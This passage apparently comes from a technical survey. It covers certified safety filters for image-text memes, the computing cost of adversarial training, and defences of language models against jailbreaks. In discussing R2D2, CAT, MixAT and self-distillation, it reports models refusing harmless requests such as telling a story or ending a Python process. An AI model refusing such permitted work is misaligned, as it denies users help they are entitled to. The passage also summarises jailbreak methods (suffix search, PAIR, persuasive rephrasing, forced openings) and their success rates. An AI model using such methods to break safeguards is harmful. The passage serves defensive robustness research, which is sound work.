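| Two extra tokens | 76.4% |
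| Four extra tokens | 90.2% |

The paper defines these percentages as the share of trials in which the attack crossed the threshold, but that would mean most certificates failed within their own budgets. Its conclusion that no certificate failed makes sense only if the figures are the average share of noisy copies labelled "safe". If so, the attack would usually have beaten a majority vote, and the filter still rejected the inputs only because it needs so few "unsafe" copies to do so. The attack's success was also estimated from only 1,000 copies, too few to tell whether the "unsafe" share had dropped below one in 22,000. The result is consistent with the proof but is a weak test of it.

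Running the filter takes up nearly all the computing time. On one H100 processor, certifying a pair for a range of text budgets took about 500 seconds, compared with 156 seconds for the image alone. The joint calculation added less than a second. At that speed, the 400 pairs would take more than two days. A faster version took 44 seconds per pair, but the average image radius fell from 2.07 to 1.55 and the average text budget from 1.48 to 1.23 tokens.

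### Appended words and changed words

The text budgets above cover only appended tokens, and the program adds noise only to those. The original caption stays intact, so the filter still recognises about 94% of the pairs under noise. But a deployed filter receives one finished message and can't determine where the original caption ends unless the application marks the boundary.

When the attacker may change any token, the program has to add noise to the whole caption. The filter's accuracy under noise then drops to about 33%, and the joint certificate covers an average of 0.33 changed tokens, compared with 1.02 for the text-only certificate. One word can determine a meme's meaning, so changing it can reverse the filter's decision. Delattre and colleagues give the example of replacing "love" with "hate" in a caption about how many people "love you".

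*Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* derives a limit from this observation. If removing K pieces of information makes a request harmless, a correct filter can't keep labeling it "unsafe" under every change of K tokens. A request that is dangerous only because it names both an action and a target has K = 2, so its largest meaningful radius is one token. The limit comes from measuring the budget in words, so better mathematics would not raise it.

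Delattre and colleagues also tried MMCert-style subsampling on 100 of the memes and certified none. The average "unsafe" share fell from 100% to 12% when each copy kept half of the text and half of the image, and to 1.8% when each copy kept 5%. They explain that the harm often depends on one word and one part of the picture. A copy that keeps half of each modality contains both only a quarter of the time.

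The paper reports that no example exceeded the threshold, but averages of 12% and 1.8% are far above 0.0046%, so this test must have used a higher threshold. The failure would probably remain with the lower one, because if each copy keeps half of the words, changing one word affects half of the copies, which is more than enough to remove a 12% share. The same holds on average at every setting the paper tested.

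The comparison is still unequal because subsampling removed words from the whole caption, while the joint method altered only appended tokens. It is fairer to compare subsampling with the joint method when noise is applied to the whole caption, where the joint certificate covered a third of a token on average. Subsampling works better when the evidence is spread out, as in RAVDESS, where most frames of a clip show the same emotion.

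### Adding sound

The mathematics extends easily to sound. The defender can add Gaussian noise to the recording too, with its own standard deviation. If the attacker shifts the image by r₁ and the sound by r₂, and the noise levels are σ₁ and σ₂, the two changes act like one change of

√( (r₁/σ₁)² + (r₂/σ₂)² )

standard deviations, and the rest of the proof stays the same. In the worked example, the image shift is 0.5 standard deviations. Adding a sound shift of the same relative size makes the total 0.71, and the worst-case score under all three changes falls from 0.53 to 0.48.

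Choosing a useful budget is much harder. Suppose a filter still works on speech with added noise whose standard deviation is 1% of full volume. With a majority vote and 100,000 unanimous copies, the certified radius is at most 3.8 times that, or 0.038. Ten seconds of sound at 16,000 values per second contain 160,000 values, so if an attacker changes all of them equally, the certificate covers a change of only about 0.0001 of full volume to each. Hussain and colleagues' loud sounds and Chen and Ghadiyaram's added voice would both be far outside that radius.

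MMCert's budget doesn't fit these attacks either. Its certificate for 8 altered audio frames covers 0.01% of a RAVDESS clip, whereas a voice repeated throughout a soundtrack changes most of it. A defender could treat each second of sound as one element, which would cover a short inserted noise, but the filter would then have to classify the clip from a few scattered seconds. A test would also need examples that are harmful only when image, text and sound are combined, and a filter that recognises them under three kinds of noise.

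### Certifying free-form answers

A safety filter has only two possible outputs. For a classifier with more labels, the same proof works if the defender treats the winning label as "yes" and all others as "no", and requires the winner to keep a majority. For a written answer, the defender needs a judge, as in the work by Seferis and colleagues. Combining their judge with the joint noise would give a guarantee about the judge's verdict, subject to the errors described above, but not about the wording of the answer.

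*Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* describes this approach for text and warns that useful certificates may remain hard to get, because the worst filter in the proof can be far worse than any real network. A tighter bound would need information about the network, such as its Lipschitz constant. Jain and colleagues find that current guarantees mostly apply to separate components such as encoders, and do not cover how a model combines its inputs, writes its answer and follows instructions.

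Certifying a chatbot's response to one message would also take more computation, because the model would have to write thousands of complete answers, one for each noisy copy, and a judge would have to read them all. LLaVA-Guard produces only one word per copy and already takes minutes per image-text pair.

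## The cost of adversarial training for image classifiers

Adversarial training requires extra computation before deployment, whereas randomized smoothing requires it for every input. An adversarially trained network therefore classifies an image as quickly as an ordinary one. Its robustness is not proven, but it can resist L∞ changes of 8/255, the usual limit for CIFAR-10, which are larger than most certificates cover.

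### Counting the work

Adversarial training looks for weights θ that keep the loss low under the worst change in the budget:

minimise over θ the average over (x, y) of [ max L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε ]

The maximum inside the brackets is the attacker's optimization problem. The trainer approximates this maximum with K steps of projected gradient descent on each batch of images, then adjusts the weights to classify the altered images correctly.

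An ordinary weight update takes one forward pass, which computes the network's output, and one backward pass, which computes the gradients. In adversarial training, each attack step adds another forward and backward pass, so an update with K attack steps takes K + 1 of each. Training with 10 steps therefore takes about 11 times as much computation as ordinary training. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Xu and colleagues, 2019) describes an ImageNet project that used 30 steps, which took 31 times the ordinary computation, and ran on 128 processors.

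In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) report that one training epoch on CIFAR-10 took 13.1 seconds with one forward and one backward pass per image. With seven attack steps, an epoch took 104.9 seconds, 8.0 times as long.

Counting arithmetic operations gives a somewhat lower figure. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) reports that 10-step training takes 9 times as much computation as ordinary training. An ordinary update takes about as much computation as three forward passes, since the backward pass takes twice as much as the forward pass. An attack step needs the gradient for the picture but not for the weights, which halves the computation in the backward pass. Each step is then equivalent to two forward passes, and 10 steps to 20. Computing the output on the unaltered picture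 adds one, and using a loss function that compares the network's outputs on the original and altered pictures adds six. The total is 27, nine times the three for an ordinary update.

This multiplier applies to the compute that training would need without the attack. That compute grows with the size of the network and the number of images, so doubling both and adding a 10-step attack takes about 36 times as much by Bartoldson and colleagues' count. Researchers first worked on reducing the multiplier.

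### Free training

Shafahi and colleagues noticed that a single backward pass can produce the gradients for both the weights and the image. Their "free" training uses the weight gradient to update the network and the image gradient to take an attack step, with almost no extra computation. But each backward pass gives only one attack step, and a one-step attack is weak. They therefore train on each batch m times in a row, so that the change to each image builds up over several steps, and divide the number of epochs by m to keep the total computation the same.

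On CIFAR-10 with m = 8, free training took 785 minutes, compared with 780 for ordinary training and 5,418 for seven-step training. Under a 20-step attack with 10 restarts, its robust accuracy was 46.3%, compared with 45.5% for seven-step training. On ImageNet, free training took less than 50 hours on a workstation with four processors and reached 43.4% at a budget of 2/255, while an ordinary network scored about 0.05%.

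Free training didn't match the slower method on ImageNet at 4/255. It reached 31.8%, while training with two attack steps reached 36.3% but took 3.5 times as long. Free training on a network with three times as many layers reached 36.0%, and took about 2.4 times as long as on the smaller network.

### Fast training

Training against Goodfellow's one-step attack takes only two forward and backward passes per update, but researchers had long dismissed it because the resulting networks failed against multi-step attacks. Wong and colleagues found that they could fix this by starting each attack at a random point within the budget instead of at the original image. The table shows their results on CIFAR-10 under a 50-step attack with 10 restarts.

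| Training attack | Unaltered pictures | Under attack | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step of 8/255 from the original picture | 85.2% | 0.0% | 12 minutes |
| One step of 8/255 from a random start | 85.3% | 44.0% | 12 minutes |
| One step of 10/255 from a random start | 83.8% | 46.1% | 12 minutes |
| One step of 16/255 from a random start | 86.1% | 0.0% | 12 minutes |
| Free training, 8 repeats | 78.4% | 46.2% | 21 minutes |
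| Seven steps | 82.5% | 50.7% | 69 minutes |

A shorter run of the one-step method reached 45% in 6 minutes, compared with 4,966 minutes for Mądry and colleagues' original training program on the same hardware. Most of this speed-up came from changes unrelated to the attack. Wong and colleagues also used techniques from speed competitions for ordinary training, mainly 16-bit arithmetic and a learning rate that rises and falls once. With these, seven-step training reached 45% in 17.5 minutes, about 280 times faster than the original program, though part of that difference came from using another network. Replacing the seven steps with one made training only 2.8 times faster again. When both methods had more time, as in the table, seven-step training was still 4.6 percentage points more robust.

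Wong and colleagues also tested their training method with exact verification, because readers could reasonably doubt such a weak training attack. For small digit classifiers at a budget of 0.1, they proved 96.8% of test pictures safe after one-step training and 96.7% after 40-step training. Exact verification took too long at a budget of 0.3 or on larger networks.

On ImageNet, their method reached 43.4% at 2/255 in 12 hours. Free training took 39 hours with the same 16-bit arithmetic.

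### Catastrophic overfitting

Two of the one-step runs in the table ended with no robustness, a failure Wong and colleagues called catastrophic overfitting. The network still resists the one-step attack used in training, but its accuracy under stronger attacks suddenly drops to about zero. Wong and colleagues recovered some of the robustness by testing a small batch with a stronger attack during training and stopping when accuracy fell. With this change, the two runs reached 38.9% and 40.4% accuracy under attack.

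In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) recorded one such collapse, in which accuracy under a 10-step attack fell from 45% to 0.5% during one pass through the data. Pan then repeated the training and saved the network every 100 batches. Between two consecutive saves, accuracy under the same attack fell from 44% to 11%, while accuracy on unaltered pictures rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine similarity between the directions of the one-step attack and a multi-step attack fell from 0.82 to zero. The one-step attack no longer produced harmful changes, so the network was in effect training on ordinary pictures.

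A weak test can miss the collapse completely. As accuracy under 10 steps disappeared, accuracy under three small steps rose to 86%.

Pan explains the collapse as a drift of the weights in a direction that barely changes the training loss. Gradient descent would do little to reverse such a drift. To test this explanation, Pan moved the weights in a straight line from their running average over recent updates to their values after the collapse. The training loss varied by at most 7.5% along this line, but the network lost 69% to 77% of its robust accuracy. The running average kept a robust accuracy of 44% to 46% throughout.

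Two other accounts of the collapse concern the training pictures. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) found that, shortly before a collapse, the attack begins to lower the loss on a few pictures instead of raising it. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor, a hidden pattern that a network has learned to link to a particular answer. All three accounts could be right, since each describes a network that has adapted to one narrow attack and lost its resistance to others.

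### Remedies under equal conditions

Researchers have proposed more than 20 fast methods, most of them designed to prevent the collapse. Some vary the starting point of the attack. Others penalise the network when its outputs differ too much between the original and altered pictures, or when its gradients change direction over short distances. Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, reimplemented these methods and used each to train the same small network, ResNet-18, for 100 passes through CIFAR-10 without extra pictures. The table gives averages over three runs, at a budget of 8/255.

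| Method | Unaltered pictures | Under AutoAttack | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-step, with averaged weights | 82.4% | 50.5% | 117 minutes |
| Multi-step, without averaged weights | 85.4% | 44.3% | 116 minutes |
| NuAT, penalty on differing outputs | 81.0% | 50.1% | 49 minutes |
| LIET, attack start without label information | 80.7% | 50.0% | 43 minutes |
| GradAlign, penalty on changing gradients | 79.4% | 48.0% | 94 minutes |
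| Free training | 75.2% | 44.3% | 33 minutes |
| One step, random start | 77.7% | 43.1% | 32 minutes |
| One step, no remedy | 69.2% | 37.3% | 33 minutes |

The last method scores well above zero because Pan and Yao keep the version of each network that did best on held-out images, which usually predates any collapse. Random starts are an unreliable remedy, with a standard deviation of 5.3 points across the three runs, compared with 0.2 or less for NuAT and LIET. GradAlign is more dependable but uses up most of the time that one-step training saves.

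Pan and Yao conclude that good one-step methods can match or surpass multi-step training. On CIFAR-10, the one-step methods use averaged weights, and they surpass multi-step training only when it does not. When both use averaging, the best one-step methods come within half a point of multi-step training and take about 40% as long to train. This saving is useful, but far smaller than one would expect from the factor of 11.

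Pan's remedy is to reset the weights to their running average whenever accuracy under a 10-step attack on held-out images falls more than 8 points below its best value. Two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without the reset, and none did with it. Average accuracy with the reset was 50.45% under AutoAttack, level with multi-step training, which takes roughly twice as long. But with only four runs, Pan calculates that the true rate of collapse with the reset could still be as high as 53%. The results also depend heavily on the threshold. In one run, raising it from 8 to 10 points delayed the reset by one pass through the data, and final accuracy dropped from 50.6% to 7.9%. In another, the collapse did not show up on the held-out images, so no threshold would have caught it.

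### What more computation buys

Bartoldson and colleagues studied how far adversarial training can go when budget is not a constraint. They trained eight image networks, with 6 million to 316 million parameters, against a 10-step attack on CIFAR-10. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, so they generated more with image models and used between 5 million and 100 million per run. They also varied the quality of these images by changing the generator or the number of steps it used. With few exceptions, each network saw each image once, so the effect of adding data did not depend on repetition.

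Bartoldson and colleagues then fitted a formula for the test loss. For synthetic pictures as good as real ones, it is

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where N is the number of parameters, D the number of training pictures, and A, B, α, β and E are constants estimated from the runs. The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second as the data grows. E is what remains when both are infinite. Worse pictures raise E and change B. The loss combines errors on unaltered and altered pictures, and a separate fit converts it into robust accuracy.

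The amount of computation, C, is about 7,822 × N × D operations. For a fixed C, the lowest loss comes from balancing the first two terms, which then both shrink at the same rate, so that

L = E + constant × C^(−αβ/(α+β))

For good synthetic images, this balance means increasing the size of the network and the amount of data at about the same rate. Earlier record-holding networks were too large for their training data. With the same amount of computation as the previous record holder, a network with 79 million parameters reached 71.6% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 70.7% for the record holder, which had 267 million. Bartoldson and colleagues trained their largest network on 500 million images, some of them repeats, using more than 10²¹ operations. It reached 73.7% under AutoAttack, the best robust accuracy published at the time, and 93.7% on unaltered images.

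The formula predicts slow progress from there. With perfect synthetic images, the lowest possible loss is 0.48, and the loss would still be 0.53 at 10²⁵ operations, thousands of times the computation used for the record network. With images from one of the better existing generators, those figures are 0.56 and 0.61. At 10²⁵ operations, switching to perfect images would reduce the loss by 0.08, more than any further increase in computation could. The lowest loss with perfect images corresponds to an accuracy of about 90%. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching that accuracy would take around 10³⁰ operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end processors.

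Faster attacks would shorten the 3,000 years only to about 330, a 9-fold saving, even if the attack steps took no time at all. Researchers would need a method that learns more from each image, or a better network design, to make the target feasible.

The prediction deserves some caution because it extends the fitted curve from about 10²¹ operations to 10³⁰ and rests on one family of networks, one kind of training loss and one small dataset. The exact ceiling is also uncertain, since a second version of the formula put the lowest loss at 0.52 instead of 0.48. The short-range predictions are better supported, because Bartoldson and colleagues used them to choose the sizes of new networks that then improved on the record.

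### Altered pictures that people misread

A ceiling below 100% could reflect a flaw in the formula or altered pictures that no longer match their labels. To find out which, Bartoldson and colleagues took the 2,629 of 10,000 test pictures that their record-setting network got wrong under AutoAttack. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 classified the altered versions and rated their confidence as high or low.

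The three people classified about 64% of the altered pictures correctly on average, compared with 44% for GPT-4. If people also correctly classified all 7,371 pictures that the network got right, their accuracy on the whole altered test set would be 90.5%, close to the predicted ceiling.

Bartoldson and colleagues counted a picture as valid if two of the four participants labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 pictures were invalid. In 39% of those, the attack had made the picture resemble another class so closely that the network's label and that of most participants were the same wrong one. The other invalid pictures no longer showed any clear object. Leaving out the 727 raises the network's score from 73.7% to 79.5% and the estimated human score to 96.5%.

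An attacker can fool a network with little robustness without altering the visible object, because the network responds to patterns that people can't see. A robust network relies more on features that people also use, so an attacker has to change those features to fool it. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier work in which attacks on robust networks fooled people more often than attacks on ordinary ones. If that pattern continues, the share of invalid pictures may grow as networks become more robust.

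The figures for human accuracy are rough. All three people were part of the research team, and nobody checked whether they would get the other 7,371 pictures right. Their accuracy was about 25 points higher on the 2,629 originals than on the altered versions, so they misread more than a tenth of the originals. Some of the human error therefore comes from CIFAR-10's tiny, ambiguous photographs. The close match between 90.5% and the predicted ceiling may also be partly luck, since an attack on a different network would have altered the pictures differently.

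The result still changes what the benchmark can measure at 8/255, because a classifier that matched human judgement perfectly would lose points on images whose labels no longer fit. Certificates at this budget would have the same problem as edit certificates for text. Bartoldson and colleagues recommend removing these images from the test and designing attacks that preserve the object, though such attacks would need a budget based on meaning.

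### Reading the leaderboards

A higher score on RobustBench would not necessarily contradict these predictions. Pan and Yao note that leading entries differ in network, training time and number of synthetic images, so a new record may come from more computation or data rather than a better method. Only a score above roughly 90% at 8/255 would contradict the predicted ceiling. A large gain without much more computation would show that the slow growth was specific to the methods in the study.

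Results under equal conditions show no such gain so far. In Pan and Yao's tests and in Pan's later work, the best fast methods reach about 50% on CIFAR-10, the same as multi-step training. The record network reached 73.7% because it was much larger and trained on about 100 times as many examples.

The generators that produce synthetic training images are themselves trained on CIFAR-10, and Pan and Yao warn that using hundreds of millions of these images may blur the distinction between training and test data. If some of them closely resemble test images, the measured robustness will be too high. This problem could affect Bartoldson and colleagues' network and any later record that relies on the same kind of data.

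Leaderboard scores also can't be compared across datasets. The ImageNet results from free and fast training used perturbation budgets of 2/255 and 4/255, compared with the usual 8/255 on CIFAR-10. The scaling formula doesn't cover ImageNet, and Bartoldson and colleagues suggest repeating the study on ImageNet and with other kinds of network.

### Costs other than computation

In their 2024 survey *Adversarial Training*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues list time as one of four main challenges, along with catastrophic overfitting, fairness and performance trade-offs. The best-documented trade-off is lower accuracy on unaltered images. In experiments by Shafahi and colleagues, free training lowered this accuracy from 95.0% to 86.0% on CIFAR-10, from 78.8% to 62.1% on CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many categories, and from 76.0% to 64.4% on ImageNet.

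Whether adversarial training is worthwhile depends on how often attacks happen. Suppose an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier gets 95% of unaltered pictures right and every attacked picture wrong, while a robust one gets 86% of unaltered pictures and 46% of attacked ones right. The robust classifier makes fewer mistakes only if attackers alter more than about 16% of the pictures. For Bartoldson and colleagues' record network, compared with an ordinary classifier that is nearly perfect on unaltered pictures, the break-even point is about 8%. Few systems face attacks that often, so the argument for robust training usually depends on mistakes under attack being much more harmful than ordinary ones.

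The trade-off isn't fixed, however. More data and larger networks improved both kinds of accuracy but required a lot of computation. The trade-off also varies between methods that need similar amounts of computation for training. In Pan and Yao's tests on CIFAR-10, a one-step method called GAT classified 85.1% of unaltered pictures correctly and 49.2% under AutoAttack. LIET gained less than a point of robust accuracy over GAT but lost more than four points on unaltered pictures.

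Adversarial training also protects against only a narrow set of changes. The training objective covers only changes within the chosen budget, so it does not reward a network for resisting a rotation, a sticker or a large change to a single pixel. After catastrophic overfitting, networks fail even against other changes of the same size as those used in training. Wong and colleagues suspect that training with one-step attacks without a proper random start fails partly because these attacks change each value by the full budget or not at all, so the network never trains on anything in between.

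Researchers have extended adversarial training to cover several kinds of perturbation, but each additional attack needs its own steps. Running two 10-step attacks on each image and training on the more harmful result takes about 21 forward and backward passes per update. Developers must still choose the kinds of perturbation in advance.

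## Adversarial training for language models and models with several inputs

Adversarial training of an image classifier with K attack steps takes K + 1 forward and backward passes per update. Training a language model takes far more if the trainer searches for attacks made of real words. Models with several inputs require additional computation because an attacker can alter any combination of the inputs.

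### Why text attacks cost more

Training a language model against jailbreaks requires prompts that currently make it comply with harmful requests. At each step of its suffix search, Greedy Coordinate Gradient runs the model on hundreds of candidate prompts and keeps the best one, because the gradient can only indicate which words to try. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) describes both this search and methods that rewrite the entire prompt as resource-consuming.

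An attack on the model's word vectors needs no such tests, because it can use projected gradient descent. Nobody could type the resulting prompt, but the trainer can feed the altered vectors directly into the model.

The table compares the two approaches, using figures from *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024). R2D2 (Mazeika and colleagues, 2024) trains on suffixes found by search. Continuous adversarial training (CAT), Xhonneux and colleagues' method, attacks the word vectors.

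| | R2D2 | CAT |
|---|---|---|
| Forward passes per attack | 2,565 | 10 |
| Backward passes per attack | 5 | 10 |
| Examples per weight update | 256 | 64 |
| Weight updates | 2,000 | 780 |
| Time per update on one A100 processor | 1,568 seconds | 3.2 seconds |

Each R2D2 attack takes 128.5 times as many passes as a CAT attack, even though R2D2 uses a short search. Xhonneux and colleagues estimate that a full search takes hundreds of thousands of model evaluations. They also report that their approach needs 299 times less computation over all of training, which matches the ratio for CAPO, a variant of CAT that doesn't train on ordinary conversations. The total they list for CAT implies a ratio of about 708, perhaps because part of each CAT batch is ordinary conversations, which need no attack.

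R2D2's time per update seems to be based on computing all 256 attacks from scratch, but in practice R2D2 reuses suffixes and refreshes them only occasionally. At the same speed, its listed total of 166 million passes would take about 110 hours on one A100. *MixAT* (Dékány, Balauca and colleagues, 2025) similarly puts R2D2's training compute at over 100 GPU-hours (hours of work on one graphics processor) for a 7-billion-parameter model. CAT's 780 updates would take 42 minutes.

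### R2D2 and continuous adversarial training

Both methods fine-tune the model to reduce the same kind of loss:

−log p(refusal | attacked request) + log p(harmful answer | attacked request) − log p(helpful answer | ordinary request)

The first term makes a refusal more likely under attack, and the second makes the harmful answer less likely. Mazeika and colleagues added the third because the model could otherwise learn to refuse everything.

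CAT works only if resistance to impossible word vectors carries over to real prompts. Xhonneux and colleagues found that it largely did, and that fine-tuning a small model in the same way without attacks gave no protection. They also report a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under vector attacks and its loss under a suffix search. However, their p-value of 0.0075 is what four data points would produce, and all the points come from versions of one small model, Gemma. The correlation is therefore weak evidence about other models and kinds of attack.

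Dékány and colleagues later tested both defences more broadly, using the plain harmful request and six kinds of attack. They counted a request as broken if at least one attempt succeeded. To measure needless refusals, they used XSTest, a set of 250 safe prompts that superficially resemble harmful ones, such as questions about "killing" a computer program. These are their results for Zephyr, an open model with 7 billion parameters:

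| Training | Cost | Harmful requests broken | Safe prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 100% | 98.8% |
| R2D2 | Over 100 GPU-hours | 77.5% | 33.6% |
| CAT | Under 1 GPU-hour | 70.0% | 50.8% |
| Rephrased requests only | – | 77.5% | 94.0% |
| MixAT | Similar to CAT | 15.0% | 74.0% |
| MixAT with searched suffixes | 8 times MixAT | 7.5% | 56.4% |

R2D2's protection was narrow. The suffix search, the kind of attack it trains on, succeeded on none of the requests, but persuasive rephrasing succeeded on 65%. Against CAT, the suffix search succeeded on 5% and persuasive rephrasing on 40%.

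It is less clear which of the two defences better resists PAIR, the attack that keeps rewriting the request. In tests by Xhonneux and colleagues, PAIR succeeded on 40% of requests against R2D2 and 10% against CAT. Dékány and colleagues found almost the reverse, 7.5% against R2D2 and 42.5% against CAT. Both groups seem to have used only 40 requests, but such a large reversal probably comes from differences in how they ran the attack rather than chance.

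Standard benchmarks can miss R2D2's needless refusals. Zephyr scored 56.2% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, before R2D2 training and 56.1% after it. Xhonneux and colleagues explain that such tests usually leave out the chat format in which the model learned to refuse. In that format, the R2D2-trained model refused "Tell me a story" but answered "Could you please tell me a story?", because the harmful requests in its training data were mostly commands. In the later tests, R2D2 answered 30% of 40 harmless commands, while CAT answered 97.5%. CAT largely avoided this sensitivity to grammar, but it still refused half of the XSTest prompts.

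### Rephrasing first, then moving the vectors

MixAT rephrases a harmful request and then attacks the word vectors of the new version. If R(x) is the set of rephrasings of a request x, training covers the inputs

x′ + δ, with x′ in R(x) and ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε

Dékány and colleagues report a running time close to that of CAT, since rephrasing requests with ready-made persuasion strategies needs no search. In some batches, the method skips the rephrasing and attacks the original request's vectors.

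Applying both changes to the same request helped more than alternating between them. A model trained on rephrased requests in some batches and altered vectors in others answered 47.2% of safe prompts, and attacks on it succeeded for 22.5% of harmful requests. With MixAT, attacks succeeded for three fewer of the 40 harmful requests, which could be chance, but the model also answered 67 more of the 250 safe prompts.

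Adding searched suffixes to MixAT blocked only three more of the 40 requests. It made training eight times as expensive and lowered the share of safe prompts answered from 74.0% to 56.4%, so it is hard to justify on this evidence.

MixAT's advantage of refusing fewer safe prompts did not hold for every model. On Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, it answered 40.0% of the safe prompts, compared with 48.4% for CAT and 98.0% without a defence.

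### Learning to turn back in the middle of an answer

Training a model to give a fixed refusal mostly changes how its answers begin. If an attack gets the model past the first few words, the model may carry on and comply. Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2026), in *Adversarial Self-Distillation*, instead train the model on the harmful answers that it gives under attack:

1. Attack the current model with several methods on 100 harmful requests, and keep the prompts that succeed.
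2. Let the model, called the student, answer these prompts. Use an automated judge to select the harmful answers, although such judges are unreliable.
3. Show a frozen copy of the same model, called the teacher, the original request and the student's answer so far. At each position, record the teacher's probabilities for the next token.
4. Adjust the student's probabilities p towards the teacher's probabilities q by reducing Σ p(v) · log(p(v)/q(v)), where v runs over the possible tokens.
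5. Merge the changes into the model and start another round with new attacks.

The teacher usually refuses the original request, and it often steers back towards a refusal even when the answer has begun badly, so the student can learn to recover at the points where it goes wrong. In every round, the student also answers harmless prompts, and the training keeps those answers close to the teacher's.

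Akhondzadeh and colleagues prove a bound on this recovery. Take any opening of an answer, and let r_S and r_T be the probabilities that the student and the teacher eventually refuse after it. If D is the total divergence between their possible continuations, then

|r_S − r_T| ≤ √(D/2)

The two probabilities differ by at most 10 percentage points when D = 0.02, but the bound allows any difference when D = 2. The bound also offers no protection if the teacher would comply. The training reduces only an approximation of D, so the proof doesn't certify the finished models.

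The next table shows results on 100 harmful requests that were not in the training set. DAT, a method from February 2026, combines vector attacks with a wide range of prompts generated by another model.

| Model and training | Harmful requests broken | Safe prompts answered |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, none | 100% | 84.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, DAT | 44% | 50.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, self-distillation | 14% | 31.2% |
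| Qwen2.5-14B, DAT followed by self-distillation | 1% | 35.2% |
| Llama-3-8B, none | 100% | 80.0% |
| Llama-3-8B, DAT | 47% | 42.4% |
| Llama-3-8B, self-distillation | 8% | 44.0% |

Self-distillation clearly beats DAT at resisting these attacks, but its lead may be smaller than it looks. The test used the same kinds of attack as the training, though on different requests. The 8% for Llama comes from the seventh of ten rounds, which Akhondzadeh and colleagues chose because it had the best test result. The two later rounds that they fully tested scored 14% and 16%. DAT's developers had reported that attacks on Qwen succeeded for only 18% of requests. Akhondzadeh and colleagues measured 44%, mainly because they ran a more successful version of PAIR, and a later group might likewise run a more successful attack on self-distillation. Akhondzadeh and colleagues didn't compare self-distillation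 with R2D2, CAT or MixAT.

The evidence that the model learns to recover is also mixed. When Akhondzadeh and colleagues forced answers to start with a few words of compliance, Qwen refused more often after self-distillation than after DAT. With eight forced tokens, both versions of Llama complied 9% of the time, but the DAT version explicitly refused more often (16% compared with 6%). Many of the DAT versions' other answers, on both models, stopped early or repeated themselves, which prevents harm but hardly corrects the forced opening.

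Finding the attacks takes a lot of computation, and fewer attempts succeed as the model improves. Each round took about 228,000 attempts. For Qwen, 32,894 of them (about one in seven) succeeded in the first round, but only 11 (about one in 21,000) did in the fifth. Each round's total is 2,280 attempts per request, fewer than the passes R2D2 needs for one short search, so it must exclude the candidates tested within each search. Akhondzadeh and colleagues report no GPU-hours, but five rounds add up to more than a million attempts, each of which requires generating and judging an answer. Self-distillation therefore loses much of the computational saving that made CAT attractive.

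Needless refusals remain its main weakness. After one round of training without the harmless prompts, Llama answered none of the safe XSTest prompts, compared with 75.6% when training included them. Further rounds still made the models more cautious. After one round, Qwen answered 70.0% of the safe prompts, but attacks could still get it to comply with 90% of harmful requests. After five rounds, it answered 31.2% of the safe prompts. It refused 68% of the safe prompts that contained a word with a second, dangerous meaning, up from 8% before training. In one case, it called ending a Python process inappropriate and then gave the commands to do it.

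### When protecting one input weakens another

Protecting one input of a model can make another easier to attack. In *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Sensor Fusion Models*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2020) found this in networks that detect cars, pedestrians and cyclists from a camera image and LiDAR, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. They trained the networks on Waymo driving scenes with one-step attacks on the image, the LiDAR points or both.

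Training against attacks on the whole image made the networks much less robust to LiDAR attacks. Training against LiDAR attacks usually made them less robust to image attacks, though by less. The training often didn't help even with the input it was meant to protect. A network that combined the two inputs at its first layer became less robust to image attacks after training on them, except when the attacks were so strong that every network failed.

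A linear example shows how such a side effect can arise. Suppose a detector adds an image signal and a LiDAR signal, each with weight 1, so reducing either signal by 0.5 lowers the score by 0.5. If training on altered images changes the image weight to 0.5 and the LiDAR weight to 1.5, the same reduction lowers the score by only 0.25 for the image signal but by 0.75 for the LiDAR signal. The detector has become more robust to image attacks by relying more on LiDAR.

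Wang and colleagues didn't establish that their networks failed for this reason, and part of the effect was a general loss of accuracy. Training on whole-image attacks reduced the first-layer network's detection score on unaltered scenes from 0.361 to 0.200, on a scale from 0 to 1. A detector that finds fewer objects in unaltered scenes will also find fewer under a LiDAR attack. One-step training can also collapse, as it does on image classifiers, and this might explain some of the failures.

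The choice of attack used in training made a large difference. When Wang and colleagues restricted the adversarial changes to the areas around cars, training did less damage to accuracy and to the other input's robustness. Training on both inputs together also reduced this damage but improved robustness only slightly. Against LiDAR attacks restricted to cars, every jointly trained network was less robust than the original network.

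### Seven combinations of three inputs

With text, sound and images, an attacker can alter any one input, any two, or all three, which makes 3 + 3 + 1 = 7 combinations. If the trainer runs a separate K-step attack for each and trains on the most harmful result, an update takes about

7K + 1

forward and backward passes. With K = 10 that is 71, compared with 11 for a single attack. In general, M inputs have 2ᴹ − 1 combinations, so a fourth input raises the number to 15 and the cost to 151 passes. Covering two kinds of attack on each of three inputs, such as changes to the whole image and changes around cars, would give 3³ − 1 = 26 combinations.

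Searching for real words would increase the computation much further, because four of the seven combinations include text. If each of those four needed a search as long as R2D2's, and the other three needed ten gradient steps each, generating the attacks for one example would take 4 × 2,570 + 3 × 20 = 10,340 passes, counting forward and backward passes separately. Attacking word vectors instead, also with ten gradient steps, would reduce the total to 140.

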